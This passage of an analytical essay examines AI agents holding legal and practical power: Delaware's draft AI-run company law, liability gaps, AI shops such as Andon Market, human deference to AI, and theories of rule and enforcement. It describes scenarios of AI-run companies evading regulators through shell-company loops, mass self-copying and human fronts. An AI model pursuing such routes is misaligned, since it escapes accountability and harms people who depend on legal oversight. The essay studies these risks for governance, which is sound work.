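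The powers would also be temporary. The sandbox would last for 30 months, each test would have to finish within 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. During the tests, AICs could deal only with organisations, because the draft's definition of "counterparty" excludes individuals. Each AIC would have to tell its counterparties when the test would end and that Delaware did not endorse it.

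An agent would therefore have real authority over an AIC's business, but the member and the state would decide how long it kept that authority. Its position would resemble that of a chief executive who had no contract and whose employer could change how she thought.

### Whether an AI could control the member

The member's powers protect people only if the member is under human control. Section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of an AIC, which rules out the simplest chain of AI-run companies. An AIC also dissolves if it loses its member, so Bayern's method wouldn't work here.

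But the draft doesn't require a human at the end of the ownership chain. The member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and nothing in the draft stops an AIC from owning one if that fits its statement of purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC can do anything a company can. An AIC could therefore own an LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The first AIC's agent would then in effect decide when the second one sued, changed its manager or dissolved.

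The chain could form a loop. An AIC sets up an LLC, and the AIC's original member then transfers its whole interest in the AIC to that LLC, so the two companies own each other. Each has a member, as the statutes require, but no human owns either of them. The result would be much the same as Bayern's memberless company, but would take one extra filing.

The sandbox makes this unlikely for now. The committee approves a particular applicant as the AIC's sole member, so a transfer to an unapproved LLC would give the administrator grounds to act. The member must also be able to terminate the agent. If the member uses a human representative, the registered agent, which receives legal papers for the AIC, must have that person's name. However, these checks depend mostly on officials noticing the arrangement. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests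 go well. Without the committee's approval process, the gap in section 81-201 would matter much more.

Other proposals close this gap explicitly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), an A-corp would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it, and publicly record any change. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) would treat an entity as dormant if its chain of control did not end with a human or an accountable fiduciary, whether the chain consisted of shell companies or machines. Delaware could get much of this benefit by adding one sentence requiring a human to control the member.

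### Who pays for the harm

Supporters present the AIC as a way to make AI agents accountable. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee, says that agents are already doing business and that no clear party is responsible when something goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity would give victims a definite party to hold responsible, and that without it the agents' business would move offshore.

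Callahan overstates the gap. A firm that uses an AI agent today generally can't escape its contracts by blaming the software, and California has barred defendants from arguing that their AI caused a harm autonomously. An AIC would give victims a new defendant, but it would also shield the member, who may have more money. Zeberkiewicz acknowledges that this liability shield is the incentive to take part, as it is for any LLC. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects to AI personhood for this reason, arguing that people could use the artificial entity to avoid liability and that courts already struggle with the moral hazards of limited liability.

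It isn't clear how well the shield would work. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. One reason for doubt is that section 81-402 of the draft requires the member to keep adding capital so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, which includes having assets that exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Under section 81-403, a creditor can enforce this obligation on the AIC's behalf.

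Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with $300,000 in assets injures someone and owes $2 million. Its assets must now exceed $2.1 million, so the member has to add more than $1.8 million, and the victim can go to court to enforce that obligation. The shield would protect the member very little. A member could reply that section 81-303 makes the debt solely the AIC's, or try to dissolve the AIC before paying. The draft does not specify which section prevails. If a court favoured the victim, the AIC would be safer for the public than its critics fear, but few investors would want one.

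Jenkins objects more simply that nobody should want a legal entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. The draft's defenders can reply that the shield doesn't cover fraud or willful lawbreaking and that criminal law still applies. This is a fair answer when an owner misuses an AIC, but it doesn't help a victim when the owner has done nothing wrong and the agent causes more damage than the AIC can pay for.

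Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He starts from the fact that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many companies, each with little capital.

For example, suppose a business has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm, and a precaution costing $60,000 a year would prevent it. If one company runs the business and holds $10 million, the owner expects to lose $100,000 a year to accidents and will pay for the precaution. Now suppose the owner splits the work equally among ten companies that each hold $1 million. The overall chance of an accident is still 1%, but only the company that causes it has to pay, so victims can recover at most $1 million of the $10 million the companies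 hold between them. The owner's expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, and the precaution is no longer worth buying.

Zucca's second concern is that many companies may run on the same model. If the model has a defect, they can all fail at once, and an insurance pool that could cover scattered accidents might not be able to cover simultaneous failures. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a failure but bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules.

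Capital requirements might not help much. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years. A shared failure with a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year could fall outside that standard, so a company might hold no extra capital against it and have no capital to save by preventing it. Zucca proposes combining the liability of companies under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring developers to hold capital to cover that liability.

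The Delaware draft would limit splitting while the sandbox lasts, because each test needs its own application and the committee could see if one owner filed ten. The duty to top up capital would also help if the member had money. But an owner could make a separate LLC with few assets the member of each AIC, and the draft doesn't combine their liabilities or make the model's developer responsible. Zucca's first two remedies would fill these gaps without abolishing limited liability.

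### Companies that copy themselves

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a late-2026 paper by Hoel and Aguirre on machine corporations, or "M-corps", which are companies run by AI without human control. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, a group of AI agents registers thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands and does business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group files court challenges and moves that company's assets to the others and to newly formed companies.

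Computer security has a similar problem called a Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many. If an AI did this with companies, each identity would be a real company with a right to sue. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a related tactic, in which an AI-run company creates a second company to do something illegal and then lets that company dissolve so that the first avoids responsibility.

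Hoel and Aguirre argue that such companies would have less reason than others to obey the law. Suppose a fraud would earn $1 million and carry a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the fraud is profitable on average. A human executive may still refuse because they could also go to prison, but nobody at an M-corp faces that risk. If the company has only $200,000 that a court can reach, its expected loss from the fine is $20,000.

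Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. They usually prove a company's guilt from what its employees knew and intended, but the evidence about an M-corp could be spread across millions or billions of reasoning logs. Delaware's presumptions of knowledge and intent would help plaintiffs in civil cases, who could rely on them without reading the logs. American criminal law places much stricter limits on letting a jury presume intent.

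Delaware's draft would keep AICs from multiplying freely, because an agent couldn't form another one without a member, a sworn filing and the committee's approval. The greater danger is ordinary companies, which people can form in minutes in many jurisdictions and which an AI could run informally. Rejecting the AIC would not remove that danger. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want every company to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They would also register AI agents under a human supervisor and use anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

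These rules would make it harder for an M-corp to use what it earned. But the paper explicitly leaves open how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, and how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. A company could easily meet a requirement for human control in name only, so officials would need to check whether the person could actually overrule the AI.

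The A-corp's proponents think that a legal identity would make AI agents easier to control. Agents need computing power whatever their goals are, and if they hold it through registered companies, courts can take it away. Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on similar grounds. This reasoning works for agents that gain more from a registered company than from operating secretly. An agent with stolen computing power, or with accomplices in a country that doesn't cooperate, might have no reason to register.

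In June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a category of non-human corporation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that such laws could produce an "AI state", in which non-human corporations would in effect rule the people. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already act as non-human intelligences that pursue profit at people's expense. The comparison is a fair criticism of companies, but it understates how much employees matter. They can refuse an order, leak a document or testify against their employer, and a company that replaced them all with copies of one model would lose those checks.

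### The state of the bill

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the Delaware proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A congressional inquiry can't stop a state from passing a company law, but it suggests that AICs might have trouble gaining acceptance outside Delaware, where most of their customers, banks and courts would be.

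Delaware replies that the sandbox would produce evidence before anyone made the law permanent. It's unclear how much of that evidence the public would see. Quinn points out that under the draft, the state's Freedom of Information Act wouldn't cover many of the records that companies submit to regulators. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders couldn't easily check it against the records.

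On 19 November Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Markovic wrote in December that it had cleared a subcommittee. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, has said that legislators won't consider it until 2027. It would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes a tax and fees. For now, no AIC exists, and no AI agent holds the office of manager under Delaware law.

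## People who act for an AI

An AI agent can get people to do things for it without holding a legal position. Some people already take instructions from AI agents at work, and others sign decisions that an AI has in effect made. These arrangements differ in who holds the status and why they go along with the AI. In some, a person or company acts as a front, holding a status in its own name while an AI makes the decisions.

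| Who acts | Who has the deontic power | The AI's hold on that person | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker whom an AI hires or instructs | The employer | Wages, and the employer's backing | The employer withdraws its backing, or the worker quits |
| A front who owns property | The front | Pay, persuasion, or needing the AI to run the property | The front refuses, sells or dies |
| An official who follows an AI's advice | The official | Trust, habit, dependence and lack of time to check | The official decides for herself, or someone replaces her |

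A worker owes his employer a duty to follow reasonable instructions. An AI's instructions bind him only because the employer has told staff to treat them as the employer's own, as it might with a foreman's. If an AI with its own cryptocurrency wallet offers someone coins for a day's cleaning and no person or company backs the offer, there is no contract. The cleaner can't sue the AI for the money and doesn't owe it the work.

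A front has far more power than a worker, so the AI has more to lose if she stops cooperating. Suppose a front owns a building worth $1 million and an AI pays her $5,000 a month to do as it asks. If there is a 2% chance each month that the arrangement will end anyway, she can expect about 50 payments, or $250,000. She would get four times as much by selling the building, and the AI couldn't take her to court. Pay alone would keep her cooperating only if it were at least $20,000 a month. Otherwise the AI has to rely on her loyalty, her fear or her inability to manage without it.

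An official who follows an AI's advice may not think of herself as acting for it, and the AI may have no aim beyond answering her questions. The arrangement is hard to notice because nobody has to agree to it.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market is a gift shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has run since April 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the startup Andon Labs took the premises on a three-year lease. It then gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to set up a shop there and run it at a profit. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, one of the two founders said they had both signed the lease. Luna isn't the tenant, whether the founders signed for themselves or for the company.

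Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire, according to blooloop. But Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna asked to be called "the AI owner of Andon Market". Luna operates the shop but owns nothing there. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna described making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" when it got stuck. The people it called the Board could close the shop at any time.

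The shop has lost money. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reported in September that the shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products, while the computing for Luna had cost about $26,000. Stock, rent and wages were further costs. Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left. An AI-run café in Stockholm has also failed to make a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that its AI costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

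Luna's staff didn't always obey it. Luna planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for each price over the phone. The staff put tags on anyway, though Luna still set the prices. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk, Felix Carson, as saying it is "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. Carson sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off.

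In August the shop made headlines when Luna "fired" a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only given warnings and arranged extra training. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew permission, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs, which alone could end the employment, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

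Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. But he also worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. *Andon Labs*, the company's Y Combinator profile, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", though humans in the loop protected the worker in this case.

Andon Market shows that people will take day-to-day direction from an AI when a company backs it. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI could get people to do on its own, because guaranteed pay removed the strongest leverage a boss usually has. The results may also be out of date. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* appeared in December, a screen in the shop listed Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model and in effect a different manager under the same name.

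### What the law would do with a hidden AI

Suppose Nora rents a workshop because an AI told her to, and the landlord has never heard of the AI. The law has several doctrines for cases where one party exercises power through another, but they generally assume that both parties are persons.

In an agency relationship, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's contracts then bind the principal. The *Restatement of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, comments that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Nora is therefore not the AI's agent, whatever they agreed. She is the tenant and owes the rent. She would also owe it if she had secretly been acting for a human being. Unlike the AI, though, that person could usually come forward and enforce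 the lease, and could sue her for ignoring his instructions.

Nora couldn't avoid paying the rent by revealing who had given the instructions. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), some promoters had ordered wine on behalf of a hotel company they had not yet formed. The hotel used the wine, and the company later collapsed without paying. The court made the promoters pay because no one can act as agent for a principal that doesn't exist.

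Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably rely on appearances a principal has created. If a company tells its bank that Nora is its treasurer, her payment orders bind the company even if the board has privately forbidden them. Her orders also bind the company if she takes every decision from an AI, though the company may have grounds to dismiss her. Companies also have to answer for AI systems they openly provide to customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal relied on negligence rather than apparent authority, but the principle is similar.

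A nominee is the registered owner of property, such as a house or shares, but holds it in trust for someone else, whose interest a court will protect. In 1804, an English court held in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* that such a trust must have someone for whom the court can enforce it, unless it is for charity. An AI can't go to court, so a trust for its benefit would normally fail. The court would probably treat the property as belonging to whoever had paid for it, or to the nominee if it couldn't identify anyone else. Many American states make an exception for trusts that support pets and let a person enforce them. A legislature could do the same for AI systems, but a person would still hold the right to enforce the trust.

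Rules against money laundering require banks to identify the beneficial owner behind any nominee, and that owner must be a human being. If a bank can't find such a person behind a company, international standards require it to record the company's senior manager instead. So a bank that found no human behind Nora's company might well record Nora, and its records would look complete.

For public offices, courts can apply the de facto officer doctrine, which keeps one flawed appointment from undoing years of licences and convictions. But in *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the US Supreme Court refused to apply it against a defendant who had challenged his judges' appointments in time. In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), the Court set aside the judgments of an appeals panel that had included an ineligible judge from a territorial court, partly because no procedure could have made that panel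 lawful.

Suppose a town discovers that its registrar of companies, who everyone thought was a human working from home, was an AI. The reasoning in *Nguyen* suggests that the registrations are void, because the town could never have appointed an AI. But thousands of businesses relied on the registrations, so a court would have good reason to uphold them, and a legislature could validate them if the court did not.

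The doctrine isn't needed if a validly appointed human registrar signs whatever an AI recommends. A disappointed applicant couldn't challenge her appointment and would have to argue that she never really made the decision. American law gives this argument some support. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over the fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for traders at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. An official therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but an applicant will find it hard to prove that she didn't.

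Under European data-protection law, producing an automated score can count as making a decision, even when someone else formally makes the final one. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores but doesn't lend money. It held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to lend. The ruling makes the company that produces the score responsible, so a legal person is still accountable for it.

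### When the office stays human and the decisions move

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious factual errors. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT on one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, on the other. The judges' signatures gave both documents the force of federal court orders until they were withdrawn, however little the judges had checked them.

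These were lapses, but an official can also lose control of her decisions without being careless. Suppose a benefits officer used to decide 24 claims a day, spending 20 minutes on each. With an AI drafting the decisions, her department now expects 200 a day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. If a proper check still takes 20 minutes, she can properly check only 24 drafts a day, or 12%. If she picks those 24 at random and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, she has about a 71% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 21%. She can therefore notice that the system is bad, but she will sign most of the individual mistakes without catching them.

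Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers who will obey it, and a firm needs workers and customers. If AI systems can do the work, institutions have less reason to keep people content, even if people keep their votes and property. This can happen without any AI wanting power. A ministry that lets an AI draft its rules works faster, so a minister who refuses to do this falls behind. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, as when firms that have grown rich by using AI lobby for laws that suit them.

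One objection is that people could ask their AI systems for help. If the systems do what their users want, and the users want to keep their influence, the users should get plenty of warning and good advice on keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the problem is competition. A minister's AI adviser could see the danger clearly and still recommend going along, because holding out alone would hurt her badly and change nothing. This reply is stronger for firms than for governments, since a government can pass a law that restrains everyone in the country at once, though not its foreign rivals.

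Another objection is that people would keep their titles. Shareholders could still collect dividends and voters could still dismiss governments, much as retired people live on their savings without anyone needing their labour. This holds as long as courts and officials honour those titles. Retired people today can rely on institutions run by people who expect to retire themselves. It is less clear why institutions run mostly by AI systems would keep honouring the claims of people they didn't need, though developers might train the systems to do so.

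Voters and ministers could also lose the ability to judge what they had delegated. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a legislature can safely delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the power back. An AI far more capable than its overseers would understand them much better than they understood it. Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Officials therefore remain free to reject even an expert's advice, but they have little basis for doing so if they can't tell good advice from bad.

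Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI systems are already damaging institutions by eroding expertise and short-circuiting decision-making. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". This seems too strong, since institutions have survived other technologies that took over skilled work. But the loss of expertise does make the damage harder to reverse, because a benefits officer who hasn't decided a claim herself for ten years can't easily go back to doing so.

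### How often people defer

Managers already consult AI about decisions their position gives them the power to make. In June 2025 the careers company Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers, and six in ten said they used AI in decisions about their staff. More than a fifth of those managers often let it make the final decision without human input. The exact figures deserve some caution because the poll was conducted online by a company with a commercial interest. Fortune (2025) noted that few employers had given their managers coherent training or guidelines on using AI this way.

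Experiments give better evidence about what people do when the advice is wrong. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for various jobs. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. They followed AI recommendations that were severely biased by race about 90% of the time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback didn't eliminate the effect. So officials may keep deferring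 to AI even when they have good reason to be careful, although a puzzle is a poor substitute for a decision in someone's own profession.

Extreme deference seems to be rare in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found a severe risk that users would act against their own values in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, for example by sending a personal message exactly as Claude had written it. But the study measured harm to the user's own judgement, so it would not count a manager who approved whatever Claude recommended.

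Some firms describe AI systems as if they held positions. In a Boston Consulting Group study that Fortune (2026) reported, nearly a third of managers presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed AI agents on organisation charts. Human staff were more likely to blame AI presented this way for mistakes. Listing an AI on a chart gives it no legal power, but it can lead people to direct their complaints at a system that can't be held accountable for the result.

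These studies show that people in general defer readily to AI, including when it is wrong, and that many managers let it influence decisions about other people's jobs. None of them measures how often judges, ministers or regulators defer, which remains largely unknown.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Two competitors, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

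According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction works well for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car gets there. It is harder to apply to the benefits officer. Deciding each claim looks like a task, but deciding 200 of them a day amounts to running part of a benefits policy. A government could hand every such task to an AI one by one without deciding that an AI should govern.

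"Keeping humans in charge" is just as ambiguous. A human was in charge of both withdrawn court orders. The phrase means little unless it requires officials to have the time and skill to reject a recommendation, and a workable alternative when they do. As reported, neither side of the dispute set out such a standard.

### Whether the AI behind a front "really" has the power

A person who owns property on an AI's behalf has the power to sell it, although people often say that such a front is only a name on a document and that whoever controls the front has the real power. The AI has influence over how the owner uses her power. Suppose Nora now owns a warehouse on an AI's behalf. If the AI wants to sell it and she won't sign, there is no sale. If she signs against the AI's wishes, the buyer becomes the owner.

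That influence may be so strong that they never disagree. To predict what would happen to the warehouse, one would then study the AI rather than Nora. In this sense the claim is correct, and the law sometimes recognizes such influence. In British company law, a "shadow director" is a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow, and such a person can owe duties to the company without being appointed. Someone who only gives professional advice doesn't count. The rule applies to a "person", so an AI that dictated every decision would not be a shadow director, and the duties would remain with the directors who obeyed it.

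The disagreement test gives a more troubling result for an official who depends on an AI. The benefits officer can refuse to sign any particular decision. But if she no longer has the time or knowledge to reach a different one, she has lost most of her ability to choose, and can only block claims or ask the AI to try again. A second AI from another developer, or a few colleagues who still decide claims by hand, would restore some of that ability.

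A title can matter even when its holders have had little power for generations. The Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from 1603, while the emperors in Kyoto formally appointed them and had almost no say in government. In January 1868, the shogunate's opponents proclaimed the restoration of imperial rule under the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji. When fighting broke out later that month, they carried his banner, and some of the shogun's allies changed sides. The emperor still held a title that other people could rally behind, but he needed their armies to enforce the authority it gave him.

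## Force, and the people who apply it

A ruler with an army but no accepted title depends on his soldiers' obedience. They can make people do things whether or not those people recognise him, but they can also refuse his orders. Writers since the sixteenth century have concluded from this that force can't replace acceptance. That conclusion depends on who the ruler's enforcers are, meaning the people or machines that carry out orders by force, and it is much less secure if they are machines.

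### Rulers and their guards

In about 1552, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how one man could hold a million people in subjection when he had only two eyes, two hands and one body. He answered that the man's subjects lend him theirs, by spying for him, filling his armies and growing the food he takes. He concluded that they don't need to fight him, because if they stopped supporting him, he would fall like a huge statue that had lost its pedestal.

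La Boétie thought that a tyrant's safety depends on a chain of people who profit from the tyranny, rather than on guards and weapons. He claimed that the Roman emperors' archers had killed more emperors than they had saved. In his account, five or six companions share the plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred maintain six thousand more, who govern provinces or manage money. Below them, perhaps millions have some stake in the arrangement. The tyrant himself has to keep only about six people loyal, and each of them has to look after about a hundred.

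Habit does much of the rest. Force subdues the first generation, but their children have never known anything else and obey without regret.

However, La Boétie's remedy, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", works only if nearly everyone resolves at the same time. Someone who refuses alone may be killed. As in the obedience game, people who all hate a ruler may keep obeying him because each expects the others to obey.

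Almost two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. By "opinion" he meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". This was true of the mamluks even though Egypt's rulers had bought them as slaves.

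Hume's version needs far fewer people to accept the ruler than La Boétie's does. A government can be secured by the opinion of the general public or of "those who have the force in their hands". Guards can sustain a ruler the public would gladly be rid of, just as Hart's officials can sustain a legal system that the public merely obeys.

Hume also thought that fear alone couldn't explain a ruler's power. A tyrant's own strength doesn't reach far, so anyone who fears him must fear what other people will do on his orders. Rewards alone can't explain it either, because people look for favours from someone who already has authority or seems likely to get it.

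La Boétie and Hume both assume that enforcers are people who can refuse. A ruler can physically force only a few people to obey by himself, so he needs others to apply force for him. He can threaten those who refuse, but only by sending other enforcers, who may also refuse. So it seems that somebody must obey him for a reason other than fear, such as pay, loyalty or a belief in his right to rule.

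That last step has a gap. Suppose that ten guards have no loyalty to the ruler, who pays them nothing, and each obeys only because he expects the other nine to shoot him if he doesn't. Hume partly recognized this when he wrote that a tyrant's power may depend on the "presumed opinion of others". The guards will keep obeying until enough of them suspect that the others wouldn't shoot. So the argument shows that a ruler needs enforcers who expect one another to obey, but not that they must be willing. He can influence that expectation but can't create it by his own physical strength.

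### Occupied countries

Searle applied his theory to force in a 2002 talk, *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*. He thought Mao's slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun was one of the dumbest of the twentieth century. A lone man with a gun, he said, is likely to be among the least powerful people in his community. Guns become socially useful when an organised group such as an army or a police force has them. To use guns as a group, its members must first be able to act together and recognise one another's positions.

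Searle granted that an army can control people who don't accept its authority. The soldiers occupying a foreign country accept that some of them are sergeants and generals, but the inhabitants may obey the army only from fear and prudence. In that case, Searle said, the army has physical control over the inhabitants but no political power over them.

He also held that political power comes from below in dictatorships as much as in democracies. Hitler and Stalin could never take acceptance for granted and had to maintain it with rewards, punishments and terror. But if terror can maintain acceptance in a dictator's own country, it isn't clear why he doesn't count obedience from fear as acceptance in an occupied one.

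A better test is how people treat the occupier's decisions. A farmer who stops at a checkpoint because a soldier is aiming at him obeys without accepting the soldier's authority. But if he registers a field at the occupier's land office, and his neighbours treat the field as his because it is registered there, they have accepted the office's power to decide who owns land, even if they hate the army that backs it.

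*John Searle on the concept of political power, the power of states* (2011) sets a much stricter condition: a government's force is political only if the people it attacks consider the attack responsible and morally acceptable. This condition is too strong, because acceptance can be grudging. Few burglars would consider their own arrest responsible and morally acceptable, but the police still have legal authority to arrest them.

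An occupying army can empty a town, guard a mine or make prisoners dig without the acceptance of the people under it, provided that its own soldiers obey. But it can't give its land office authority over people who ignore the office's decisions whenever no soldier is watching.

### Withdrawing help

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the dependence of rulers into a strategy for resisting them. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

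- authority, meaning people's belief in the ruler's right to command
- people who obey and assist
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, meaning the punishments the ruler can impose

Sharp argues that subjects can restrict all six sources of a ruler's power by withdrawing their cooperation. Brian Martin calls this the consent theory of power in his review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. The theory covers state employees as well as the public, since Sharp's account in *Social Power and Political Freedom* includes the ruler's paid "helpers" and agents.

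A ruler who punishes people still depends on their cooperation, because punishment works only if they fear it enough to start cooperating again. Jailing every striking train driver in the country won't make the trains run. A ruler who wants detailed control over people's lives needs even more help, since somebody has to read the letters, check the permits and keep the files.

Sharp also addresses how people can refuse together, a problem La Boétie skipped. They need organisations that can act independently of the ruler, such as unions, churches, towns and professional bodies, which Sharp calls loci of power. If a ruler has destroyed or taken over these organisations, he can deal with opponents one at a time. Sharp adds that disobedience must be widespread and continue under repression.

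Refusal to obey is most dangerous to a ruler when it spreads to the enforcers. *Nonviolence versus capitalism* recounts that when French generals staged a coup in Algeria in 1961, conscripts stayed in their quarters and many pilots flew their planes out of the generals' reach. The coup collapsed within days.

Sharp concludes that the theory that power derives from violence is false. But he says in the same passage that the effect of disobedience depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them and how far the ruler depends on them. That dependence can change with who does the work. Capable AI systems and robots could supply much of the labour and skill on Sharp's list, along with a good part of the material resources and punishments. They couldn't supply authority in his sense, because it consists of people's beliefs, though they might try to influence those beliefs. A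 ruler who got everything else from machines might not care much about lacking authority.

Martin thinks the theory fits a dictator facing his subjects better than it fits a system such as capitalism, which has no single ruler to disobey. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would raise the same problem. If a thousand ministries and firms had each handed their decisions to AI systems, it would be hard to say whom people should stop obeying.

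### People the ruler doesn't need

Johan Galtung, the founder of peace research, and the political scientist Ralph Summy asked what happens when a ruler doesn't depend on the people who refuse to cooperate. In *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence*, Summy argues that a ruler can be as ruthless towards subjects he needs nothing from as towards subjects he considers less than human. For example, a miners' strike hurts a government that needs the coal, but if the government wants only the land above the mine, the strike gives it no reason to bargain.

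Galtung thought that people whom a ruler can ignore could still succeed by working through others. They win the sympathy of a third group, who either matter to the ruler or can influence someone who does. Galtung called this "the great chain of nonviolence" and, according to civilresistance.info, set it out in a 1989 chapter in a book about Israel and Palestine. He thought people would need such an intermediary if the ruler regarded them as too unlike himself to listen to them.

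Summy uses the American civil rights movement as an example. He argues that white power-holders in the South depended very little on Black Southerners, but the movement's protests moved many people in the North. Northern voters had influence over the national government, which pressed the South through legislation and court rulings. In the Vietnam War, the American government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists, but it did need the cooperation of American voters, soldiers and draft resisters.

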